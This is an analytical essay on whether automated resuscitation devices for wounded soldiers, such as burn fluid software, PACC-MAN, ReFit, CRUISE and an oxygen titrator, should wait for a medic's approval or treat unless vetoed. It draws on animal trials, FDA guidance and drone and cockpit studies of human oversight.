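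The researchers still expected advisory systems to reach patients first, partly because a closed-loop system might take several years to get regulatory approval. Romanowski and Palmieri (2017) write in *Pediatric burn resuscitation* that most physicians are uncomfortable with a completely closed loop, though they cite no survey, and that this discomfort led to software whose advice physicians can reject. *Protocolized resuscitation of burn patients* (2016) argues that the main advantages of advisory systems are revealing trends, keeping staff aware of the patient's condition and encouraging the team to talk.

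In the 2008 tests, most errors occurred when a cable came loose or the urine meter wasn't level, and shaking the meter produced false readings. Loose cables and tilted meters would be much more common on a stretcher or an evacuation robot. When the software detected no urine for ten minutes, it sounded an alarm and prompted the nurse to check the catheter for a fault. A blocked catheter and a failing kidney both give a reading of zero, but they need different responses.

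The approval step also has a drawback, because it allows clinicians' habits to affect how much fluid patients get. *Burn Resuscitation* describes a review by Cancio and colleagues in which clinicians were significantly less likely to reduce fluid when urine output was high than to increase it when output was low. The staff in the 2011 study seem to have had the same habit, since they tended to give more fluid than the software advised. An automatic pump would have reduced the fluid when its algorithm called for it. Nobody has shown that burn patients would do better as a result. The review of closed-loop systems reports that the Army's automatic prototype had not reached the market by 2022.

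### Why burns can wait longer than bleeding

Suppose the software recommends raising the fluid rate from 400 to 480 ml an hour, and the nurse answers half an hour late. The patient misses 40 ml, about 0.4% of the 9.7 litres that patients on the software received on average in their first day of intensive care. If the recommendation was wrong and she approved it on time, he gets an extra 80 ml before the next check. A delay or mistake in any one adjustment does little harm, so waiting for the nurse's review adds little risk and can stop a run of errors from building up.

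The slow cycle also keeps the queue short. If reading the meter, entering the numbers and setting the pump takes 3 minutes per patient, the queue model from the previous section predicts a mean time from prompt to new rate of 6 minutes with 10 burn patients and 12 minutes with 15. Either delay is acceptable for an hourly adjustment, but a 12-minute wait for a first transfusion could be dangerous for a patient who is bleeding heavily.

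This tolerance applies to adjusting fluid, not starting it. According to Romanowski and Palmieri, delays as short as 30 minutes in starting resuscitation can increase complications and deaths among burned children. In one patient whom Salinas, Drew and colleagues monitored continuously, urine output responded within five to ten minutes of a change in the infusion rate. They attribute the hourly schedule to manual care and suspect it is too slow for the best results.

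It also doesn't cover a medic who is gone for most of a day. Fluid needs are highest in about the first 13 hours after a burn and then fall steadily, so a rate that was right at hour 12 becomes too high if nobody lowers it. The fluid may run out much sooner, since a one-litre bag lasts two and a half hours at 400 ml an hour. After that, an unattended patient gets no fluid, whether the pump is automatic or waits for approval, unless someone has connected a larger supply.

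### Assisted fluid management in surgery

An anaesthetist is nearly always present in an operating theatre to respond to a device's recommendations, so surgery is a good place to learn how often experts agree with them. Assisted fluid management software, sold as Acumen AFM, predicts whether a bolus (a quick dose of fluid) would make the heart pump more blood with each beat. It adjusts its predictions based on how the patient responded to earlier boluses, and prompts the anaesthetist to consider a new bolus when one seems likely to help. The software began as a fully automatic controller but reached the market as decision support. According to the review of closed-loop systems, neither its algorithm nor its response time suits haemorrhagic shock.

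The most detailed figures on refusals come from *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, which tested a related system in abdominal surgery. The system proposed each 100 ml bolus and the anaesthetist accepted or refused it. Across 19 patients it proposed 205 boluses, and the anaesthetists accepted 165 (80%). They refused 26 because the measurements were invalid, due for example to an irregular heartbeat, a poor signal or interference from the surgery. They refused the other 14 because they read the patient's circulation differently. In five patients, the anaesthetist also gave a bolus that the system hadn't proposed.

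The investigators had hoped that at least 95% of boluses would be acceptable in nearly every patient. Eight of the 19 patients fell short, and an independent committee stopped the study early. At least 30 of the 40 refusals must have come from those eight, since the other 11 each had an acceptance rate of 95% or more. If the system had acted on its own, some patients would have received several unwarranted boluses and others none, and errors are more harmful when they are repeated in the same patient.

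If the anaesthetists were right every time, the system's accuracy was 80%. If the system had detected the invalid measurements itself and withheld the proposals based on them, 165 of the remaining 179 proposals (92%) would have been acceptable. Most of the benefit of human review in this study came from noticing bad signals, and software could probably do part of that. It would have to for an unattended casualty, because nobody would be there to refuse the treatment.

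Acceptance shows only that an expert thought a bolus reasonable, not that it worked. The heart's average output, adjusted for body size, was above the study's threshold in 15 of the 19 patients, but an average over a whole operation can't show what any single bolus did. The *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* describes a feasibility study of the commercial software by Joosten and colleagues in 46 patients having major abdominal surgery. A larger international trial, set out in *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention*, compares the software with each hospital's usual care. It should show whether the advice improves recovery, but no group receives automatic boluses, so it can't show whether waiting for approval is better than automatic delivery.

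### How the FDA treats advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. The current guidance on the exemption is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or patterns of sensor signals.
- It works from medical information, such as test results and patient records.
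- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Urgent advice fails the last of these. FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. In one of its examples, software that recommends care for chronic back pain can escape enforcement, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot. The transcript of a March 2026 briefing, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. (A later section covers experiments in which pilots approved faulty actions.)

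Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidance doesn't say where urgency begins. In one example, FDA treats a prediction of heart trouble within the next 24 hours as too urgent for the exemption, which suggests that hourly burn advice would be too.

The exemption therefore gives recommend-and-wait little advantage in casualty care. A pump that continuously analyses arterial pressure fails the criterion on sensor signals whether or not it waits for approval. FDA regulates such a pump as a device, as it does Burn Navigator, but doesn't forbid it. The guidance also doesn't rank the two defaults by safety. If anything, its reasoning counts against relying on approval in an emergency, because it assumes that a hurried clinician can't check the advice properly.

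Regulation still seems to favour devices that only give advice. According to the review of closed-loop systems, regulators generally consider decision support safer and easier to approve, although it saves clinicians less mental work. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to add an approval button even to a device meant for places where nobody may be free to press it. If the user is a comrade with brief first-aid training, the exemption probably wouldn't apply even to advice that isn't urgent, because it covers only software meant for health professionals.

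## Devices that treat until someone intervenes

Most automatic resuscitation devices treat without waiting for approval, and they continue until the patient improves, the supplies run out or someone overrides them. PACC-MAN, which controls fluid and blood pressure drugs, is unusual because its developers built it with an approval button and later removed the button.

### PACC-MAN without its approval button

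Johnson calls the years with the button, from 2015 to 2018, "Wait for consent" and the period since then "Manage by exception". Johnson says the design changed because the old version had to wait for a person to react on every cycle. Johnson and two other developers co-founded Certus Critical Care, a company that contributes to the project, so they have a commercial interest in the automatic version.

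*Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* sets out the rules that PACC-MAN followed in pigs. The target was a mean arterial pressure between 60 and 70 mmHg, averaged over the previous minute. Below 50, the system gave fluid and raised the norepinephrine at the same time. Between 50 and 59, it first gave a test dose of fluid, 5 ml per kilogram over two minutes. If the pressure rose by at least 5 mmHg, the system relied mainly on more fluid, and otherwise mainly on norepinephrine. Above 70, it reduced the norepinephrine. The result of a test dose expired after four treatments or an hour, so the next fall in pressure led to a new test.

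The researchers removed 30% of each pig's blood, blocked the aorta with a balloon for half an hour and then returned the blood. When automatic care began, the pigs were no longer bleeding. They were in shock mainly because the injury had relaxed their blood vessels, which is the kind of shock that vasopressors treat best. Over 255 minutes, five pigs spent 77% of the time in the target blood pressure range and 15% below it. Most of the low pressure came in the first hour, when the typical pig was below 60 mmHg for 46% of the time, compared with 1% afterward.

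The study had no control group, and its five pigs are a favourable sample because the researchers excluded three others that started the experiment. One had an error in its pump rates, one died early after mistakes in the injury procedure, and one died suddenly during automatic care for no clear reason.

These results only partly support Johnson's argument about reaction time. PACC-MAN intervened about 8.5 times an hour. If one medic oversaw ten such patients and took 30 seconds to approve each treatment, the mean time to an answer would be 1.7 minutes under the earlier queue model. That delay could matter in the first hour, when pressure is very low, but it probably matters much less afterwards.

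In *Precision Automated Critical Care Management* (2023), Ganapathy, Patel and colleagues randomised 12 pigs to the original algorithm or a refined one. Excluding test doses, the typical dose of fluid followed a dip in blood pressure to about 58 mmHg, and the pressure was back at 60 within about two seconds. The original version delivered only about 4 ml of a 350 ml dose in 1.5 seconds, so the fluid can hardly explain the recovery, and many of these dips were probably ending anyway. These figures suggest that if a medic had taken a minute to respond, the delay would have done almost no harm and might have spared the pigs some fluid.

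### The same blood pressure with half the fluid

The refined algorithm gave smaller doses, stopped them sooner and capped the fluid for each episode of low pressure. It also used urine output and lactate, and added a second vasopressor, vasopressin, when the norepinephrine dose was high. As a result, the typical pig received 37.5 ml of fluid per kilogram instead of 67.5. (The paper's abstract gives 26.9, but its text and results table give 37.5.) For a 70-kilogram patient, that would be 2.6 litres instead of 4.7 in just over four hours, not counting a steady background drip.

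Both groups spent about 80% of the time in the target range, so a medic who glanced at the blood pressure could not have told which pump was giving nearly twice as much fluid. The original algorithm gave nearly five litres in four hours, an amount that studies of trauma patients have linked to worse outcomes when given over a whole day.

The system gives the extra fluid because of how it tests for need. In 39 of 41 tests, the dose raised the pressure enough for the algorithm to classify the pig as fully responsive to fluid. But Ganapathy and colleagues observed that fluid kept raising the pressure even in pigs that clearly had enough or too much already. They suggest that young, healthy pigs may respond unusually well, and concede that a rise in pressure does not prove a need for fluid. The cap on each episode limits the harm, but a patient who is bleeding slowly will have repeated episodes,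 and the cap resets with each one.

One pig in the refined group had a twisted bowel that had cut off the blood supply to its small intestine. PACC-MAN kept supporting the pig's blood pressure with fluid and high doses of norepinephrine and vasopressin, and the researchers found the twist at the post-mortem. The soldier in the opening example would be in a similar position if his wound reopened.

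A medic needs a readable display to catch something like that. Johnson's early version showed streams of numbers on a black screen that only an engineer could follow. The current one has coloured zones, the reason for each action, the last 30 minutes of readings, a time-stamped log and an override one tap away on every screen. This would suit a medic who returns after six minutes, but after an hour away she would have to read the log to see how far the dose had climbed. Johnson doesn't list a running total of fluid among the features. The Army's burn software displays that total, which would have distinguished the two groups of pigs.

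### One cycle of ReFit

A team at the University of Pittsburgh built a slower controller called ReFit. It works in 15-minute cycles, with five minutes to treat, five for the treatment to take effect and five to measure the result. *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* (Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes how ReFit chooses each treatment.

| Check | Measurement | Rule |
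|---|---|---|
| Is circulation insufficient? | Mean arterial pressure and heart rate | Treat if pressure is below 60 mmHg or heart rate is above 110 |
| Will fluid help? | Pulse pressure variation | Under 10%, no fluid; 10% to under 30%, 5 ml/kg; 30% to under 50%, 8 ml/kg; 50% or more, 10 ml/kg |
| Is arterial load low? | Pulse pressure variation divided by stroke volume variation | Reduce norepinephrine only if the ratio is above 1 |

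Pulse pressure is the difference between the highest and lowest blood pressure in one heartbeat. When a patient is on a ventilator, each breath briefly changes how much blood returns to the heart. If the heart is short of blood, its output changes noticeably from beat to beat, and so does the pulse pressure. Pulse pressure variation is the largest pulse pressure minus the smallest, divided by the average, over 20 seconds. Stroke volume variation is the same calculation for the amount of blood pumped in each beat. The ratio of the two variations indicates how much tone the arteries have, and so whether blood pressure is likely to stay up if the dose of the drug is reduced.

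For example, a 70-kilogram casualty on a ventilator has already received blood and calcium, which ReFit gives first. His pressure is 52 and his heart rate 124, so his circulation is insufficient. His pulse pressure swings between 28 and 40 mmHg, a variation of 12/34, or 35%, so ReFit gives him 8 ml of salt solution per kilogram, or 560 ml, over five minutes. At the end of the cycle his pressure is 57 and the variation has fallen to 8%. More fluid is unlikely to help, so ReFit starts norepinephrine at 0.03 micrograms per kilogram per minute and can raise the dose in small steps to ten times that rate. Later, his pressure stays above 60 for a full cycle without more fluid and the ratio is 1.2, so ReFit begins to reduce the dose.

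Unlike PACC-MAN's test dose, this method predicts the response to fluid before giving any, but the prediction is unreliable in patients breathing without a ventilator, as many casualties are. ReFit treats only shock from lost blood or relaxed vessels. It cannot treat air trapped in the chest or an injured heart, so someone has to rule those out before connecting it.

Pinsky and colleagues cut the livers of anaesthetised pigs, packed the wounds with surgical pads and started ReFit 30 minutes after the pigs reached severe shock. All 12 treated pigs survived to the planned end of the experiment at about three hours. Four travelled by helicopter during treatment, two of them after an ambulance ride. Many needed more fluid and norepinephrine as time went on, so ReFit was keeping them stable rather than curing them.

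ReFit's cycle is slow enough that other defaults would also work. Ten patients would produce only 40 decisions an hour, and a medic who took 30 seconds over each would answer in 45 seconds on average, including the time a decision waits its turn. ReFit could also announce each action and give her a minute or two to veto it. The case for letting it act on its own therefore depends more on the medic being absent than on her being too busy.

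### When the signal disappears

As the team moved one of the pigs out of the ambulance, the cable that carried its blood pressure signal came loose. The norepinephrine continued at the same rate. ReFit had no disconnection alarm, and the people with the pig took 10 minutes to discover the fault. Restarting the system took another 15. When the signal came back, the pig's pressure was above the target, and ReFit lowered the dose.

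The designers meant ReFit to hold the norepinephrine at its current dose and give no new fluid when it has no signal. Holding the dose is safer than stopping it for a patient who depends on the drug. But a patient who started bleeding again during those 25 minutes would have received no extra treatment, and one who was recovering would have received too much norepinephrine. The team has since added more secure connectors and an alarm, which helps only if someone is close enough to hear it and reconnect the cable.

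The newer Pittsburgh system, CRUISE, does the opposite. It makes the same three checks as ReFit but can use sensors that don't enter an artery. These sensors are easier to fit in the field, but they can lose their reading when blood pressure is very low, which is when the patient most needs treatment. If the signal disappears, CRUISE therefore follows a backup rule and gives fluid and vasopressors until the signal returns.

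Poropatich (2026), in *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion*, reports a test in pigs with cut livers. The backup rule took over in every animal, on average 8.6 minutes after the injury. All the pigs reached the target, in an average of 46.5 minutes, compared with 52 minutes in an earlier study that used an arterial line. The blood pressure signal was present for 94% of the resuscitation, but the gaps seem to have included some of the most dangerous minutes.

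The backup rule was very unlikely to be wrong in this experiment because every pig was bleeding. On a stretcher or a robot, a sensor can also slip off a patient whose blood pressure is fine. If 40 of every 100 lost signals came from severe shock and 60 from loose sensors on patients who needed nothing, p in the earlier decision model would be 40%. With no medic there, treating would be better than not treating only if delay did more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong treatment.

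That condition probably holds in the first minutes after a serious wound, when p would also be higher. It may not hold three hours later, when a stable patient's signal disappears as the robot hits a rut. CRUISE's rule seems better for early resuscitation, and ReFit's for a patient who is already stable. A device could also check other evidence before choosing between the two rules. If a separate heart monitor still shows 80 beats a minute, a loose sensor becomes more likely, though some people in severe shock have a normal heart rate.

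The university describes CRUISE as semiautonomous. Procyk explains in *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts* that this means it supports human decisions without replacing them. Poropatich's account uses both "closed loop" and "decision support". These labels don't specify what CRUISE does when nobody answers. If it normally waited for permission but its backup rule still acted without approval, a loose sensor would be enough to turn a recommend-and-wait device into one that treats on its own. The programme's observational study in patients could show how often the signal drops out and why.

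### Controllers that aim only at a pressure

The US Army's adaptive resuscitation controller is faster than either Pittsburgh system. It estimates how strongly a patient's pressure responds to each volume of fluid and adjusts the flow to match. *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* reports that it brought bleeding pigs to their target pressure in an average of two minutes with whole blood, and in 4.3 minutes with salt solution after a second bleed. It then held them there for two hours each time.

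The fast controller overshot its target by 14% when it gave blood. With a target of 65 mmHg, pressure would peak at about 74 mmHg, above the 70 mmHg at which the Army's own test rig simulates faster bleeding. The researchers also report that the controller sometimes used large volumes of fluid because it was designed only to reach the target. They ask for more clinical guidance on how aggressive it should be. An unsupervised controller needs a more cautious target, since nobody will notice if a dressing starts to leak.

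Army engineers are now adding vasopressors. Lopez and colleagues tested ten versions of a norepinephrine controller on the hydraulic rig, starting from three pressures. Some overshot the target and others never reached it, and the team chose three for further tests. The rig shows whether a controller can hold a pressure, but it has no organs, so it can't show whether the dose would leave them with too little blood. Lopez and colleagues list hidden blood loss among the risks of giving vasopressors too fast or in high doses.

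In *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* (2011), Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues asked 20 anaesthetists to manage a computer-simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A closed-loop controller managed the same case. On average, it started fluid five and a half minutes earlier than the anaesthetists, and it gave 2.7 litres compared with their 2.0. The simulated heart pumped 5.9 litres a minute under the controller and 5.2 under the anaesthetists, while average blood pressure was nearly the same.

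The anaesthetists had no other patient, and five minutes into the bleed the experimenters told them that the patient was losing a lot of blood. They still reacted later than the controller, which relied mainly on pulse pressure variation, a measurement that changes before blood pressure falls. A recommend-and-wait device could have given the same early warning, so this result is at least as much evidence for the algorithm's detection as for letting it act without approval.

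The comparison also gave the controller an advantage, because the researchers built both the controller and the simulated patient from the same patient records. Two of the researchers jointly owned a patent on the system. The researchers tested the controller with false readings, and errors of up to ten percentage points in pulse pressure variation made no significant difference to its performance. But the controller also received the simulated patient's exact heart output, which no medic in the field could supply.

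The fluid controller's designers said they would never deploy such a system without direct supervision. The controller could choose how much fluid to give but not which fluid. They warned that in a slow, steady haemorrhage it would keep replacing blood with salt solution "until the patient died of anemia". A limit on total fluid would stop the dilution, but the patient would still need blood and someone to stop the bleeding.

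### Automatic oxygen in hospital patients

The largest trial of a treat-until-stopped device in this field, SAVE-O2 AI, tested the O2matic PRO100, which adjusts the flow of oxygen between 0 and 15 litres a minute using readings from a clip on the patient's finger. Too little oxygen can damage organs, and too much may also do harm and wastes the supply. *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance*, a trial in patients with chronic lung disease, describes an O2matic device that adjusts the flow every second, based on the average reading over the last 15 seconds.

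Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) describes the trial, which included 300 adults at four American hospitals who needed oxygen because of lung illness, injury, burns or emergency surgery. The device treated 152 of them for up to three days. Nurses and respiratory therapists adjusted the oxygen for the other 148, typically checking every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. The target oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein that is loaded with oxygen, was between 90% and 96%.

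Patients on the device spent 85% of the time in that range, compared with 63% under manual care. Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. Time above 96% fell from 29% to 9%, while time below 88% fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%. Over a typical 42 hours of treatment, the device prevented about seven and a half hours of excess oxygen and about half an hour of low oxygen.

The trial showed no clear benefit to the patients' health. On the device, 14 patients had breathing failure severe enough to need stronger support and four died, compared with 11 and five under manual care. These numbers are too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. Douin reports in *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* that the device used about 2,300 litres of oxygen per patient per day, compared with 2,990 under manual care. That saving would matter to a medic with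 a few cylinders, but the uncertainty range includes no saving.

Each patient wore two finger sensors, one for the device and one for the hospital's monitors. Automation increased the time in range by 28 percentage points according to the device's sensor, but by only 14 according to the hospital's. Disagreement between the sensors would produce such a gap. If the device's sensor reads four points higher than the hospital's, the device will hold its own reading at 93%, which is in range, while the hospital's sensor shows 89%, which is not. The hospital's sensor may have similarly overstated the time in range under manual care, if the nurses used its readings. The true gain could lie between the two figures, but judging an automatic device by its own sensor is likely to overstate its performance.

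In one patient, a poor signal caused the device to raise the flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute during sleep. The patient later had a nosebleed. A device can detect a missing reading more easily than a wrong one. The investigators responded by requiring humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute, which protects the nose but does not stop a false reading from raising the flow. The consequences would be worse in an evacuation robot, because a 400-litre cylinder that lasts over two hours at 3 litres a minute would be empty in 27 minutes at 15. The patient might then have no oxygen when they actually needed it.

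The PRO100's alarms sounded only in the patient's room, so the investigators kept the hospital's sensor connected to central monitoring, where it could still alert nurses elsewhere on the ward. The trial didn't report how often staff overrode the device, which makes it hard to tell how much of the safety record is due to the algorithm and how much to the people watching it. Even a low number of overrides would be ambiguous, because staff may leave a device alone when it is right or when they aren't paying attention.

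The patients were also fairly stable. The investigators screened 2,663 people and excluded those they expected to soon come off oxygen or need stronger breathing support. They excluded another 65 because the clinical team could not accept a random choice of method. The device's battery lasts up to three hours, while a robot evacuation in Ukraine can take a day.

The US military paid for the trial with casualty care in mind. Kelley (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, quotes Vik Bebarta, an Air Force Reserve colonel, who argues that such a device would free a medic to do everything else. The device was not cleared for sale in the United States at the time, and the team plans to study it next in emergency transport and before patients reach hospital.

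### Few tests of one default against the other

In SAVE-O2 AI, the manual group lacked both the automatic valve and the algorithm's advice, so the trial can't separate their effects. Researchers could have measured the effect of the approval step by comparing the automatic group with a third group, in which the device displayed a recommended flow and a nurse approved it.

Most studies of shock have the same gap, because an expert is present throughout and a casualty near the front doesn't have one. Johnson reports that PACC-MAN matched bedside surgeons in pigs, but cites no experiment that compared its two modes. Ahmed compared six pigs under the Johns Hopkins system with six under expert guidance. *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* reports similar performance in rats whether fluid and norepinephrine were controlled automatically or by a physician, although the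 automatic group reached the target range sooner and spent 74% of the time in it, compared with 60% for the physician's group.

*Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017) is a rare direct comparison of the two approaches. Researchers bled seven healthy volunteers on three visits and replaced the loss in a different way each time. A closed-loop system used an average of 4.2 ml of fluid per kilogram, a semi-automatic system that assisted a person's decisions used 5.6, and a standard formula used 30. All three restored the target blood pressure within an hour. Most of the reduction in fluid came from using an algorithm, since the two computer-guided methods differed by only about 100 ml in a 70-kilogram person, which is small next to the variation between volunteers.

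This agrees with the sheep experiment on burns, where technicians did nearly as well as the computer. In both studies, somebody was always there to carry out the advice. Three untreated pigs in the Pittsburgh liver experiment come closest to showing what happens when nobody responds to a waiting device. Two died within an hour, and the third was still in shock after three hours. But the researchers had not packed those pigs' wounds either, so comparing them with the 12 survivors exaggerates ReFit's contribution.

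Most evidence from human patients comes from operating theatres and intensive care. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* describes a two-hour study of 40 patients after heart surgery. Patients whose norepinephrine was adjusted by a controller had low blood pressure 1.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those under standard care. These patients had lines in their arteries and staff close by. Studies of automated treatment for severe haemorrhagic shock have almost all used anaesthetised animals, which don't move, pull out sensors or breathe unpredictably.

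The same review describes a trial by Joosten and colleagues that used both defaults in the same patient. During surgery in 38 people, a controller adjusted the norepinephrine automatically, while separate software only advised on fluid. Blood pressure stayed near its normal level for more of the operation than when staff did both jobs by hand. The division makes sense because norepinephrine wears off in minutes and fluid doesn't. But an anaesthetist had to act on the fluid advice, so a bleeding casualty alone on a robot would have received the drug and no fluid.

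## Whether people catch more errors by approving or by vetoing

In the decision model, approval has an advantage only if a medic catches more wrong treatments when she must approve each one than when she can veto it. Medical trials have not measured this. SAVE-O2 AI, the large oxygen trial, did not report how often staff overrode the device. Most of the evidence comes from studies of airline pilots and of people supervising simulated drones.

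### Drone experiments with both defaults

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators search for targets with up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception. The software's advice was always correct for some operators and correct 95% of the time for others. Operators performed clearly better under consent than under either alternative, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. But Cummings and Mitchell note that a later study by some of the same researchers found no difference.

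Consent probably did well in the first study partly because the operators were sitting at their screens and answered proposals quickly, so waiting did little harm. If a pump were right 95% of the time and the medic were slow to answer, waiting for her approval would be better only if a wrong treatment did more than 19 times as much harm as the delay. This holds even if she caught every mistake when asked for approval and none when given a veto.

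*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) compared management by consent, where the automation waits for approval, with management by exception, where it acts unless vetoed, in an unmanned-aircraft simulator. The operators were pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background. Performance, workload and situational awareness did not differ significantly between the two defaults or between the three groups. The defaults may work equally well, or the study may have been unable to detect a difference.

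The most detailed figures come from the experiment in which 12 people each supervised four drones. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports it in full. Nine of the 12 were military officers or officer cadets. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person flew two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each version of the software.

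| Version | Level of automation | Who armed and fired | What the software provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | The operator | A table of targets and times |
| Passive | 2 | The operator | A colour-coded timeline |
| Active | 4 | The operator | The timeline, warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Super active | 6 | The software, unless the operator vetoed | The timeline and a countdown of up to 30 seconds |

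The super active version, with the veto, did best on several measures. Its users left drones waiting for less time and understood the current situation better, but were no better at predicting what would happen next. In the busy mission, they scored significantly higher than users of the active version, but not the other two. In the quiet mission, the four versions did not differ significantly.

This was not really a test of approval against veto, because no version of the software proposed a shot and waited for the operator to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, which would have worked that way, because they considered it too similar to the levels they tested. Porat and colleagues group levels 4 and 5 together as consent, which would make the active version the consent condition. But that version's suggestions concerned the schedule, such as delaying a strike to spread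 out the work, and its users decided on every shot themselves.

The scoring was also lenient towards mistakes. Destroying an average target earned 45 points, and destroying one that the operator should have spared lost 45. This makes H equal to B in the decision model, so software that is right more than half the time should act without asking. If hitting a friendly target counted ten times as much as missing an enemy one, the break-even accuracy would be 91%, and the veto version might no longer do better.

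### Eight wrong shots

During each mission, operators received messages, with a sound alert, that certain targets were now off limits. There were two such targets in the quiet mission and three in the busy one, so the 12 operators had about 60 chances to make a mistake, though probably fewer because a drone had to reach the target first. In eight cases, the operator fired anyway or let the software fire. Manual operators made the most of these errors, and users of the veto version made more than users of the passive and active versions.

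Eight errors are too few to rank four versions of the software. If all four were equally safe, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 88% of the time. If people caught 60% of errors when approving and 50% when vetoing, an experiment would need about 385 errors under each default to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This experiment had about 15 for each version.

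Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the veto version, because operators seemed content to let the software fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. Automation bias can't explain all the errors, since the manual operators had no automatic firing to trust and still made the most. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the manual operators had settled into a routine of scanning and firing, or had too little time between the cancellation and the deadline. A medic who has approved nine sensible doses in a row could easily approve the tenth out of habit.

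Workload had a clearer effect than the software version. Seven of the eight errors happened in the busy mission. Errors occurred in 19% of the opportunities for error there, compared with 4% in the quiet mission, a statistically significant difference. Reducing the number of decisions an overloaded medic has to make may therefore prevent more mistakes than replacing approvals with vetoes.

Users of the veto version correctly stopped 13 arming or firing actions, but they used the veto button for only five. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, although that took more steps. Operators knew from the message, not the countdown, that a target was wrong, and many chose to correct the plan instead of waiting to cancel the shot. Similarly, a medic who finds a leaking dressing may want to stop the pump from raising the dose until she has repacked the wound, which would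 be better than cancelling one dose at a time.

Automatic firing did not free much of the operators' attention, either. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare attention by timing people's answers to questions in a chat window. Overall, users of the veto version took about as long as manual operators, and both groups took longer than everyone else. The researchers think users of the veto version had to work harder mentally to keep track of a task they were no longer doing. If so, an automatic pump may save a medic less effort than its supporters expect, at least while she is supervising it.

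Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be acceptable when a wrong action has severe consequences, as with weapons, but that higher automation may suit reconnaissance. A pump fits neither description well, because a wrong dose and a late one can both kill. A drone that does not fire usually loses only a target.

### Approval in the cockpit

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested approval with 30 experienced Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots were asked to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot could have caught. In some, the instruction itself contained incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automatic systems carried it out inappropriately.

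The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction wrongly, and most likely to miss this when the automation did more than they expected.

On a pump, an order to raise the blood pressure of a soldier with uncontrolled bleeding would be the equivalent of incompatible goals. The automation would do more than expected if the pump started two treatments when the medic thought she had approved one. PACC-MAN, for instance, combined fluid with norepinephrine when a pig's pressure was very low. If a device with that rule requested permission only to "treat low pressure", a medic who expected fluid would also have approved a drug.

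Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Telling people to pay more attention would fix neither problem. A request that lists each drug, its dose and how long the pump will give it would at least let the medic compare the plan with what she expected.

The experiment had no veto condition, so it doesn't show that vetoing would have caught more errors. It does show that approval can fail even when trained people give it. For illustration, suppose that delay does a quarter as much harm as a wrong treatment (B = 1, H = 4), and that a calm medic approves 20% of wrong treatments when asked and vetoes 30% when the device will otherwise act. The device then needs to be right more than about 67% of the time for acting unless vetoed to be better than waiting for approval. If time pressure makes her approve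 60% of wrong treatments, the break-even accuracy falls to 29%. Time pressure would probably make her veto fewer of them as well. If she vetoed only 10%, the break-even accuracy would be 55%.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most strongly preferred automation that waits for approval, and the main reason they gave most often was control. Preferences shifted towards automation that acts unless vetoed when workload and time pressure were high and when the task was less critical. Treating a bleeding casualty is both urgent and critical, so it is unclear from the survey which default medics would prefer. Preferences are also weak evidence of what is safe. In the same survey, 78% of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many found it too easy or too difficult to override.

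### When to override a running treatment

A medic supervising a pump that treats continuously has no set moment for a decision, so she has to choose when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied the same problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes, with controllers intervening only when something went wrong. Four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot worked through an imagined incident under the proposed rules. In it, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped transmitting its altitude just after reporting that it had started a climb, while a stream of rush-hour traffic was about to cross its path.

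One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble", and they had little evidence that most of the aircraft were in danger. If they controlled only the nearest few, they couldn't be sure what the aircraft behind would do. If they asked every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, the messages would overwhelm them. A general warning would be of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

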